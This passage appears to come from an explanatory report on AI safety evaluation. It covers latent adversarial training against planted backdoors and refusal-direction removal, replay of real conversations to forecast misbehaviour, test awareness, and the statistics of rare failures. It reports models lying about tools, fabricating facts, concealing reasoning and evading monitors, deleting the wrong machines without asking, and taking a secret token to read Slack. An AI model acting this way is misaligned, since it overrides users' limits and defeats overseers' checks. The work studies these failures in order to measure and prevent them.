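For botnets, the unrealistic and realistic attacks shifted the data in nearly the same direction, with similarities between 0.88 and 0.97, and both shifted it by less than the distance to the nearest example. On the Neris data, both attacks most changed the number of bytes sent through a port that botnets commonly use. The unrealistic examples broke the arithmetic of real traffic (for instance, a total no longer equalled the sum of its parts), but they still trained the detector not to rely on the measurement that a real attacker would manipulate.

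For malware, the similarity was only 0.39. The realistic attack had an average aggressiveness of about 42, compared with 0.02 for the low-compute attack, so the detector trained on tiny changes of the wrong kind. A slower method that followed the known rules about program files did no better, which suggests that following some of a domain's rules is not enough to make an example useful.

The text results fit this pattern less well. The attack that needed less computation introduced misspellings, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy", while the realistic one replaced "poorly" with "faintly". Both attacks moved sentences in similar directions and by similar distances in the model's internal space, but the misspelt sentences were bunched together in a smaller part of it. Dyrmishi and colleagues think this is why training on them gave only partial protection. Misspellings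 are also possible inputs, since anybody can type "pKorly", so a text classifier may need to handle them whether or not doing so protects against other attacks.

The explanation is plausible but not established, since it rests on only three kinds of task. The malware result may also have another cause. The detector was a random forest, which has no gradients for the attack that needs less computation to follow, so the researchers generated that attack's examples against a separate neural network. Some of these examples may have taught the detector little because they exploited the neural network's weaknesses.

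### Latent adversarial training

The same idea can apply to a model's internal states. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to protect models against failures that nobody has found yet, without needing an input that triggers them.

Split a model into early layers, which turn an input x into activations, and late layers, which turn these into an answer. Let L be the loss, a measure of how wrong the answer is compared with the correct answer y. Ordinary adversarial training looks for weights θ that achieve

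minimum over θ of Σᵢ maximum over δ of L(late(early(xᵢ + δ)), yᵢ)

where δ is a change to the input no larger than a chosen size ε. For each example, the training procedure first finds the change that does the most damage and then adjusts the weights so that the model copes with it. Latent adversarial training moves the change to the activations:

minimum over θ of Σᵢ maximum over δ of L(late(early(xᵢ) + δ), yᵢ)

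Casper and colleagues state that real inputs cannot produce all of these altered states, and they consider this an advantage. Suppose a backdoor makes the email agent approve a refund whenever it sees a secret phrase. A developer who does not know the phrase cannot train on it. But the phrase works by changing the model's activations, and a search over activations might find a similar change. The model would then learn to give the right answer despite that change.

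The researchers tested this by planting backdoors, which they call trojans, and then training the models further on clean data. They also used attacks not used in training. For an image classifier, latent adversarial training gave the best trade-offs between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness. On a combined measure of the two, it improved on ordinary adversarial training by 68% for 18 unseen kinds of attack, by 68% for backdoors triggered by a small patch in the image, and by only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by natural features of a photograph.

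The gains for text were smaller and less consistent. A classifier for detecting descriptions of injuries improved by about 1% more with latent adversarial training than with the ordinary method. In Llama 2 7B, latent adversarial training weakened backdoors more than the ordinary method on one dataset and less on another, although the backdoors were the same. In some runs, training of either kind strengthened a backdoor. The comparison is also limited because the "ordinary" method for text changed embeddings rather than words, so neither method trained on sentences that somebody could send.

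These backdoors were simple, such as a keyword that triggers a nonsense reply. The experiments do not show that the method would remove a backdoor protected by a digital signature, or one whose designer expected this kind of training.

Casper and colleagues did not aim to stop an attacker who can change activations, and later results suggest that the method offers little protection against one. In the comparison by Mishra and colleagues, the model with latent adversarial training resisted every "Here" attack, which is a possible attack. But it complied with 91% of harmful requests under steering, which creates internal states that could not otherwise occur.

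Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied how latent adversarial training changes the way Llama 2 7B represents refusal. They compared the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests. After the training, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences, compared with 54% in the original model. Refusal had become more concentrated, although they had expected the training to spread it out.

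They then removed each model's own refusal direction from its activations and sent it 520 harmful requests. The model with latent adversarial training refused 16.9% of them, the original 20.4%, and a model trained with changes to its embeddings 38.1%. The difference between the first two figures may be chance, but latent training clearly did worse here than embedding training. It offered somewhat more protection against refusal directions taken from other models. However, someone with the weights would compute the direction from the model itself, so this protection matters little once the weights are released.

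### What the protection costs

Training against extreme conditions can make a model worse at its ordinary work. The clearest case is the method that best resisted tampering in the tests by Che and colleagues. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the model's score on the biology test by more than ten percentage points, but the model had lost much of its ability to write fluently. It scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original. This damage makes the model hard to misuse, but it also means the shop could not use it to answer customers.

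Training on realistic examples can also make a detector worse at telling malicious traffic from harmless traffic. When Dyrmishi and colleagues hardened a botnet detector on another set of traffic, called Virut, the chance that it would rank a malicious connection above a harmless one fell from 80% to 72% with realistic examples, but only to 79% with impossible ones. Both kinds of training stopped every attack in the test, so the impossible examples were the better choice here even without counting the time they saved.

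Casper and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training with small pixel changes often made their image classifier more vulnerable to other types of attack. Latent adversarial training did better but was less predictable and took more effort to set up. Its results depend on which layer the developer perturbs, and no principle determines how large the changes should be. Changes that are too small may miss the failure, while overly large ones can push the model into states unrelated to any real input.

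Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. If a developer trains the email agent to treat every slight sign of fraud as fraud, it may turn away honest customers whose emails resemble a scam. Abbas and colleagues mention that developers try to limit this by training on borderline prompts, which are safe requests that look like harmful ones. But their test after removing the refusal direction used only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score. The shop would need to give the agent ordinary refund requests before and after the training and count how many deserved refunds it refuses.

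## Testing with realistic use and replayed conversations

A count of wrongly refused refunds is only useful if the test requests resemble the ones customers send, so testers replay real emails. In June 2026 OpenAI published a detailed account of replaying ChatGPT conversations, which it calls deployment simulation. The company also compared its forecasts with the released models' behavior, which shows where replaying old conversations predicts real use and where it doesn't.

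### How the replay works

Williams and colleagues divide the method into five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including the old model's reply.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
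4. Write grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, use them to count how often it occurs in the new replies, and freeze both the instructions and the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose the shop replays 20,000 emails and the new agent grants an undeserved refund in 12 of them, which gives a forecast of 60 per 100,000. If the actual rate after the switch is 90, the forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI measures errors this way, dividing the larger number by the smaller, so a forecast of 135 would have been equally wrong.

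The tester does not have to imagine what customers might ask, and can cover more situations by paying for more computing time. But some of the replayed inputs are, strictly speaking, unreachable. In a long email thread, the old agent wrote the earlier replies, but after the switch the new agent will write its own. Many long threads could therefore never occur exactly as the shop replays them.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of OpenAI's reasoning models between August 2025 and March 2026. About 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. A GPT-5 model graded the replies.

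The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, but replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they could not have influenced the new forecasts. However, the new forecasts were not strictly pre-release predictions.

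### Predicting the direction of change

A developer deciding whether to release a model will want to know which kinds of misbehaviour are about to become more common. OpenAI's existing way to find out was to test each model on hard prompts, past conversations in which its models had misbehaved. These tests covered nine categories of disallowed content, so the three changes of model gave 27 comparisons:

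| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Simulation predicted the direction | Hard prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The simulation was much better at predicting large changes. Its only error among these was for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

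Part of the gap of 12 to 7 comes from one category, extremism. The hard prompts for extremism produced no violations in any of the earlier or later models compared, so they could not show whether violations were becoming more or less common, and Williams and colleagues counted all three ties as misses. Without extremism, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. The ties are still a weakness of the hard prompts, because extremism did become more common in two of the three releases.

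The researchers also chose the 13 cases using the real rates, which are not available before release. A developer who sees a predicted rise cannot tell whether it is one of the large changes, which the simulation nearly always got right, or one of the small ones, where it did little better than chance.

### Predicting the rate

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across 60 forecasts for three models. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91. Some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, so any method that put them in roughly the right order would produce a high correlation.

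Assuming that each rate will stay the same is a harder forecast to beat. These are six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
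| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In the first three rows, the simulation was more accurate than the assumption of no change, and in the last three it was less accurate. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories overall, and the registered statistical test found no overall advantage (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. When a new model behaves much like the old one, the simulation's errors can be larger than the change it is meant to measure.

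The result also depends on how the test scores a forecast. If a behaviour occurs K times in N replies and the forecast rate was p, the score is

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

where lower is better. This gives common behaviours more weight. A twofold error costs about 100 times as much for a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies as for one that occurs three times. Large losses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking therefore outweighed the gain on lying about tools. A developer who worries most about rare but serious behaviours might prefer a different score.

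The simulation's estimates were better than those from hard prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this as a confirmed result. Before the correction, the simulation's estimates had been better in eight of the nine.

The method's best discovery was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, their automated audit found it. This suggests that replay can reveal a kind of misbehaviour that nobody was looking for, although the evidence is one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight. Calculator hacking was also the method's worst forecast. The simulation for GPT-5.4 predicted that it would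 nearly disappear, but it tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

### Faulty simulation or changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people send different messages after the release. To separate the two, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. If the simulation were perfect, this rerun would give the same rates as real use. The total error is then a product of two parts:

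actual / forecast = (actual / rerun) × (rerun / forecast)

Suppose the shop forecasts 10 undeserved refunds per 100,000 emails, gets 12 when it replays the new agent on the new month's emails, and finds 30 in real use. The change in emails accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the faulty simulation for a factor of 2.5, which multiply to give the threefold error. The two errors can also partly cancel.

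For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed. The small traffic error also suggests that replaying threads containing the old model's replies adds little error. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out only a few months apart and had similar uses, so the traffic error may not stay small after a bigger change.

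Traffic also changes while a model is in use. In the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than between successive models. OpenAI edited its standing instructions during that time, which may explain part of this variation. The researchers sampled conversations from long periods and now think recent ones would have been better.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a way to reduce the effect of a faulty simulation. OpenAI simulates both the new and old models on the same conversations, rather than comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's real rate. If the simulation misses half of all cases for each model, the ratio of their rates is still correct. But the ratio will be wrong if the simulation distorts one model's rate more than the other's, for instance because only one model depends heavily on web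 search.

With this method, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would increase by 40% in GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It judged the increase acceptable because the rate was still low. According to the card, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. Improving the simulation is worthwhile, but a developer that keeps no working copy of the old version cannot check whether its earlier forecasts were right.

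### When a model recognises a test

Even a realistic request gives a misleading result if other clues reveal the test and the model behaves differently because of them, which is the problem of evaluation awareness. Suppose the email agent falls for a certain fraud 5% of the time when it takes the email to be real, but 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects 99% of test emails and 5% of real ones, the failure rates are

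in the test: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%

in use: 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 5% ≈ 4.8%

The test makes the agent look about 30 times safer than it is, and sending more test emails would only make the shop more confident in the wrong figure. The signs of a test are part of the input, so an email that contains them may never come from a customer, even if its request is ordinary.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also used monitors to search the original model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight.

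| Source of conversations | Detector called it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations largely involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

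These figures are strong evidence that replayed conversations look more natural than conventional tests, but they do not show that a model could never tell a replay from real use. The detector judged whether each conversation was a test, rather than picking the replay out of a pair. This method also measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted. Being recognisable does little harm to a test such as a maths contest, where the model is supposed to try its hardest anyway.

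Metagaming is a broader concept than test awareness, because a model can think about graders or monitors without deciding whether it is in a test. OpenAI explains that metagaming matters even when a model behaves well, because a model that follows the rules because it expects a monitor to catch violations may break them where it believes nobody is watching, such as in a setting with strict limits on keeping data.

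Such reasoning can emerge without training on safety tests. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that stage included no alignment tasks. Later training can make the reasoning less visible. On a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model had started to behave well for better reasons or had merely stopped writing down its suspicions.

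Newer models also seem harder to convince that a simulation is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on coding tasks from OpenAI staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mix of models, so part of the gap between them and the replays may reflect the models rather than the simulation. Still, developers cannot assume that the near-equal rates found with GPT-5.2 will hold for later models.

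Outside testers had the same difficulty. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra hard hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside the exercise, and in its reasoning it often considered that they might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that the target is fake, the test overstates the danger. The institute does not know whether Astra behaves this way, and a model can be wrong about what is fake, as the Claude models were when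 they attacked real companies.

### Simulated tools for agents

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model takes actions as well as writing text. To replay last month's emails, the shop would need the order database and the courier's tracking page as they were at the time. The shop also cannot let an untested agent issue real refunds, because any wrong refunds during the test would do the real harm that the test is meant to predict.

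OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model make up the tool results. The candidate model asks for a file or runs a command, and the simulator returns what the real tool would plausibly have returned. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that a repeated command gets the same result, including any temporary failure
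- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a database of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

Researchers measured realism by showing a judge model the start of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asking which was real. A judge that could not distinguish the two would choose the simulated ending half the time. The judge chose it 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four kinds of help.

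A score near 50% means that this judge could not find a difference, though one may still exist. Later results were a little lower, with the simulated endings winning 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra, although a newer model judged them. The original session is also less useful when a new model works differently, because it contains no results for commands that the old model never ran. The simulator may therefore be least reliable for the models that differ most from their predecessors.

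Some evidence suggests that the forecasts are still useful. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would overstep its instructions in serious ways more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work.

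OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with Astra and found 34 serious violations, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference remained after excluding tasks in which either model's output showed awareness of a test. In one replay, a user asked Astra to find out why some notifications arrived twice. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, the company's chat system. An adversarial search might never have tried such a request because it doesn't look hostile.

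### WildChat as a public substitute

Outsiders cannot run these simulations on OpenAI's data because the conversations are private, so Williams and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT study with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by giving people free access to older OpenAI models if they agreed to have their chats released.

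Estimates from replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is therefore useful for roughly estimating how common a problem is, but not for deciding between two similar models.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that replayed WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, although the original chats predate that behaviour. Results were weakest for six categories that the researchers link to tool use, such as lying about tool results. Errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme misses probably account for most of that figure, but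 it is plausible that the method does worse in these categories, because WildChat contains little tool use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning, and seeing it helps a grader distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. In the main study, hiding the reasoning raised the average error for the deception-related categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for one category, concealing uncertainty.

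Public data allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, their ranking and Petri's agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. The researchers do not know whether this is because everyday failures predict serious ones or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday failures. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but the two judges could share a bias.

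### What replayed conversations leave out

The main study excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, so the missing conversations could differ in ways that matter for safety. The study also excluded use of the models through other companies' software, which would include the shop's agent. The shop could therefore learn little about refunds from a forecast for ChatGPT and would have to replay its own emails.

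Old conversations contain few requests for things the old model could not do. If the new agent can open attachments, hardly any of last month's emails will come from customers who wrote expecting that. Replay therefore works best for an update that changes little. The shop needs other tests for new features, deliberate attacks, and failures too rare to appear in the sample.

Users also adapt within a conversation. The simulation generates one reply and stops, but a customer who gets a vague answer may become angry, add details or try a different story. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That may hold for ordinary chats but not for the email agent, where a refund often follows several rounds of argument.

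Every rate in these studies is based on what a grader flagged. Because the studies use the same grader for the forecast and the later measurement, the two can agree perfectly while both are wrong. If the grader missed half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast would still look accurate. A grader can also make the opposite error. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused the grader to report fabricated facts where there were none.

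Graders are also less reliable on misbehaviour that their instructions do not describe. OpenAI tested this on its monitor for coding agents by removing the description of each known category of misbehaviour in turn. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at least moderate, but it rated fewer than half of them serious. The company's reviewers mainly read cases rated serious.

Many of the deception categories depend on the model's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to write down incriminating thoughts and can sometimes evade the monitors when told to. A fall in the measured rate of deception could therefore mean that the model deceives people less or that its reasoning reveals less.

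This work is difficult for outsiders to check because the conversations are private. OpenAI chose the conversations, built the simulation, supplied the graders and measured the outcomes. It registered its forecasts in advance, which limits how far it could adjust them to fit the outcomes, and the researchers disclosed corrections that counted against their method. But an auditor would need the private conversations to confirm that 12 of the 13 predictions were correct. The auditor can make a separate forecast with WildChat, but still has to rely on OpenAI for the real rates to compare it with.

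## What a clean test shows about rare failures

Replaying 200,000 conversations gives a good estimate of the rate of a failure that occurs 50 times in 100,000 replies, but it will almost certainly miss one that occurs once in ten million. A tester who finds no failures can still use a short calculation to work out how common they might be, but it relies on assumptions that often don't hold in real tests.

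### The rule of three

Suppose a developer draws a million conversations at random from those a model will have in use, and the model behaves well in all of them. If the model fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of a clean result in n independent draws is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The developer wants to know which failure rates would make a clean result surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

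n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a million conversations without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3 failures per million. That rate would still allow about 3,000 failures in a billion conversations, and people send ChatGPT a billion messages in less than ten hours. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule's formal statement to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

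Models with quite different failure rates can pass the same test:

| True failure rate | Chance of a million clean conversations | Expected failures in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Less than 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 3 in a million | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 10 |

The test reliably exposes a model that fails once in 100,000 conversations, but it can hardly distinguish the last two rows.

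The 95% confidence level means that a model that fails more than 3 times per million would get a clean result less than 5% of the time. The probability that a model with a clean result is below that rate may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test. The bound also covers only failures that the grader recognises. If the grader misses half of them, the true rate could be 6 per million.

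The rule can be reassuring for a small business. If a shop that receives 20,000 emails a month replays 20,000 emails and the agent grants no undeserved refunds, the upper bound is 15 per 100,000, or at most three bad refunds a month, which the shop can probably afford. Any system that passes as many test inputs as it will later receive real ones has the same upper bound of three failures. A developer with a billion users cannot test on that scale, and for some kinds of failure even three would be too many.

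### A hundred thousand years of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before today's chatbots. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper by Butler and Finelli from NASA's Langley Research Center, considers software whose failure could kill people and which may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. At that rate, one machine would run for an average of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before failing. By the rule of three, a clean test would have to last three times as long. Running 10,000 machines at once would cut the average wait for a failure to about 11 years, but Butler and Finelli note that budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten machines.

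They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to measure how fast the failure rate falls as programmers fix each bug they find, then extrapolate. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Waiting for the last of those bugs to appear would have taken about 340,000 years.

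The other idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But the teams may make the same mistakes. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the failures were independent. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

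AI developers who combine several safeguards face the same difficulty. Suppose the shop's agent falls for one fraud in 1,000 and its email filter misses one in 1,000. If the two failed independently, one fraud in a million would get past both, but an email that reads like an honest complaint may get past both for the same reason, so the real figure could be close to one in 1,000.

Butler and Finelli's basic argument applies beyond aircraft because it treats the software as a black box that receives inputs and gives right or wrong outputs. The result depends only on the failure rate and the number of trials. Whether testing is practical depends on how fast a tester can run trials compared with how fast real inputs arrive. They calculate that a system receiving ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing to meet the ten-hour requirement. A system receiving one input a month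 would need only 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second.

The shop's agent is closer to the slow system and ChatGPT to the fast one. Running many copies of a model in parallel is easier than building more aircraft computers. But generating a billion test answers takes about as much computing as generating a billion for users, and a person or program must then judge them.

Black-box testing cannot demonstrate that software is extremely reliable, though such software may be possible. Butler and Finelli saw two unattractive options: accept a less demanding requirement, or give up measuring reliability by experiment. A developer who gives up measuring has to rely on other evidence, such as a proof about the software's structure.

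### The evidential ceiling

Instead of asking for an upper bound, Kaur asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The tester compares two hypotheses: the model has an elevated failure rate, p₁, or an acceptable one, p₀. The likelihood ratio for n clean answers is

Λ = ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

The tester takes the earlier odds that the rate is elevated and multiplies them by the ratio Λ to get the updated odds. If Λ is 1, the odds don't change. If Λ is near 0, the result is strong evidence that the rate is acceptable. The evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. With a fixed set of prompts, no result favours safety more than a clean one, so the clean result sets the limit on how reassuring the test can be.

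Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one. For someone who starts with even odds, the results are:

| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | Λ after 520 clean answers | Remaining chance that the rate is elevated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a clean result is good evidence against that rate. A model with a 0.1% failure rate has a 59% chance of passing all 520, so a clean result is only weak evidence against that rate. If a model were equally likely beforehand to have a 0.1% failure rate or to never fail, a clean result would still leave a 37% chance that it has the 0.1% rate.

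The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, the regulator should require a ratio of 0.01 or lower. That takes 915 clean answers for an elevated rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not say which harms are that rare, because nobody has measured most of the rates.

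Kaur uses the same mathematics to defend benchmarks against critics who call them worthless. If the elevated failure rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This is correct but easy to misread. The elevated rate predicts about five failures, so a single failure also favours the acceptable rate, only less strongly. A failure that the tester can reproduce also shows that the model is capable of the behaviour, and no number of clean answers can disprove that.

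The same calculation applies to red teaming. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, and the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. With fixed prompts, and failure rates of 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for safe ones, a tester would need about 4,400 clean answers to learn as much.

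Now suppose the attack succeeds against 90% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones. It fails against 10% of each, so the ratio of the failure rates is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, and the tester learns nothing from a failure. A failed attack is informative only if safe models resist it more often than unsafe ones do, even if a high success rate makes the attack look like a demanding test.

These success rates are invented, and real ones are hard to get. The tester can measure one by running the attack on a model with a known weakness. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. The other rate is harder to measure because the tester needs a model known to be safe.

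### When many tests count as few

The rule of three and the likelihood ratio both multiply the chances of separate results, which is valid only if the tests are independent. The prompts can differ in risk. If the developer draws each conversation separately and at random, the chance of failure on each draw is the average rate. The independence assumption fails when tests come in groups.

Suppose somebody writes 1,000 prompts and has a program reword each one 1,000 times. If the model treats all versions of a prompt alike, the million tests provide only 1,000 separate results, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per 1,000 instead of 3 per million.

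Usually the versions are only partly alike. Kaur uses a correction from survey statistics called the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average size of a group and ρ is the correlation between results within it. For groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. This is an approximation, and Kaur warns against putting the reduced number into an exact formula for the upper bound.

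Sampling several responses to each prompt also creates groups. Anthropic reported in 2023 that Claude 2 had given a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users.

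Red teamers can also overcount by treating each message as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the model's last answer, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again without using what the first one revealed, preferably with a different person.

### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures discards information, because a model that refused 1,000 dangerous requests may have come much closer to complying with some than with others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to predict failures in a larger set of prompts. It measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. If the behaviour is writing a particular sentence, a tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate this chance by multiplying the probabilities of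 the sentence's successive tokens, even if the model never writes the sentence during the test.

The next step is to estimate how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of prompts increases. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Among the highest scores, they assume that the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ follows a straight line, aψ + b, where a is negative. For one prompt in n, that share is 1/n, so

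ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n. Converting the score back to a probability gives

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

The formula implies that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose the best prompt in 100 works once in 10⁶ attempts and the best in 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast exponent is then 2.67 for the best prompt in 10,000, or about one success in 460 attempts, and 1.78 for the best in 100,000, or about one in 60. A developer who had seen no failures in 1,000 prompts would have reason to worry about a larger deployment.

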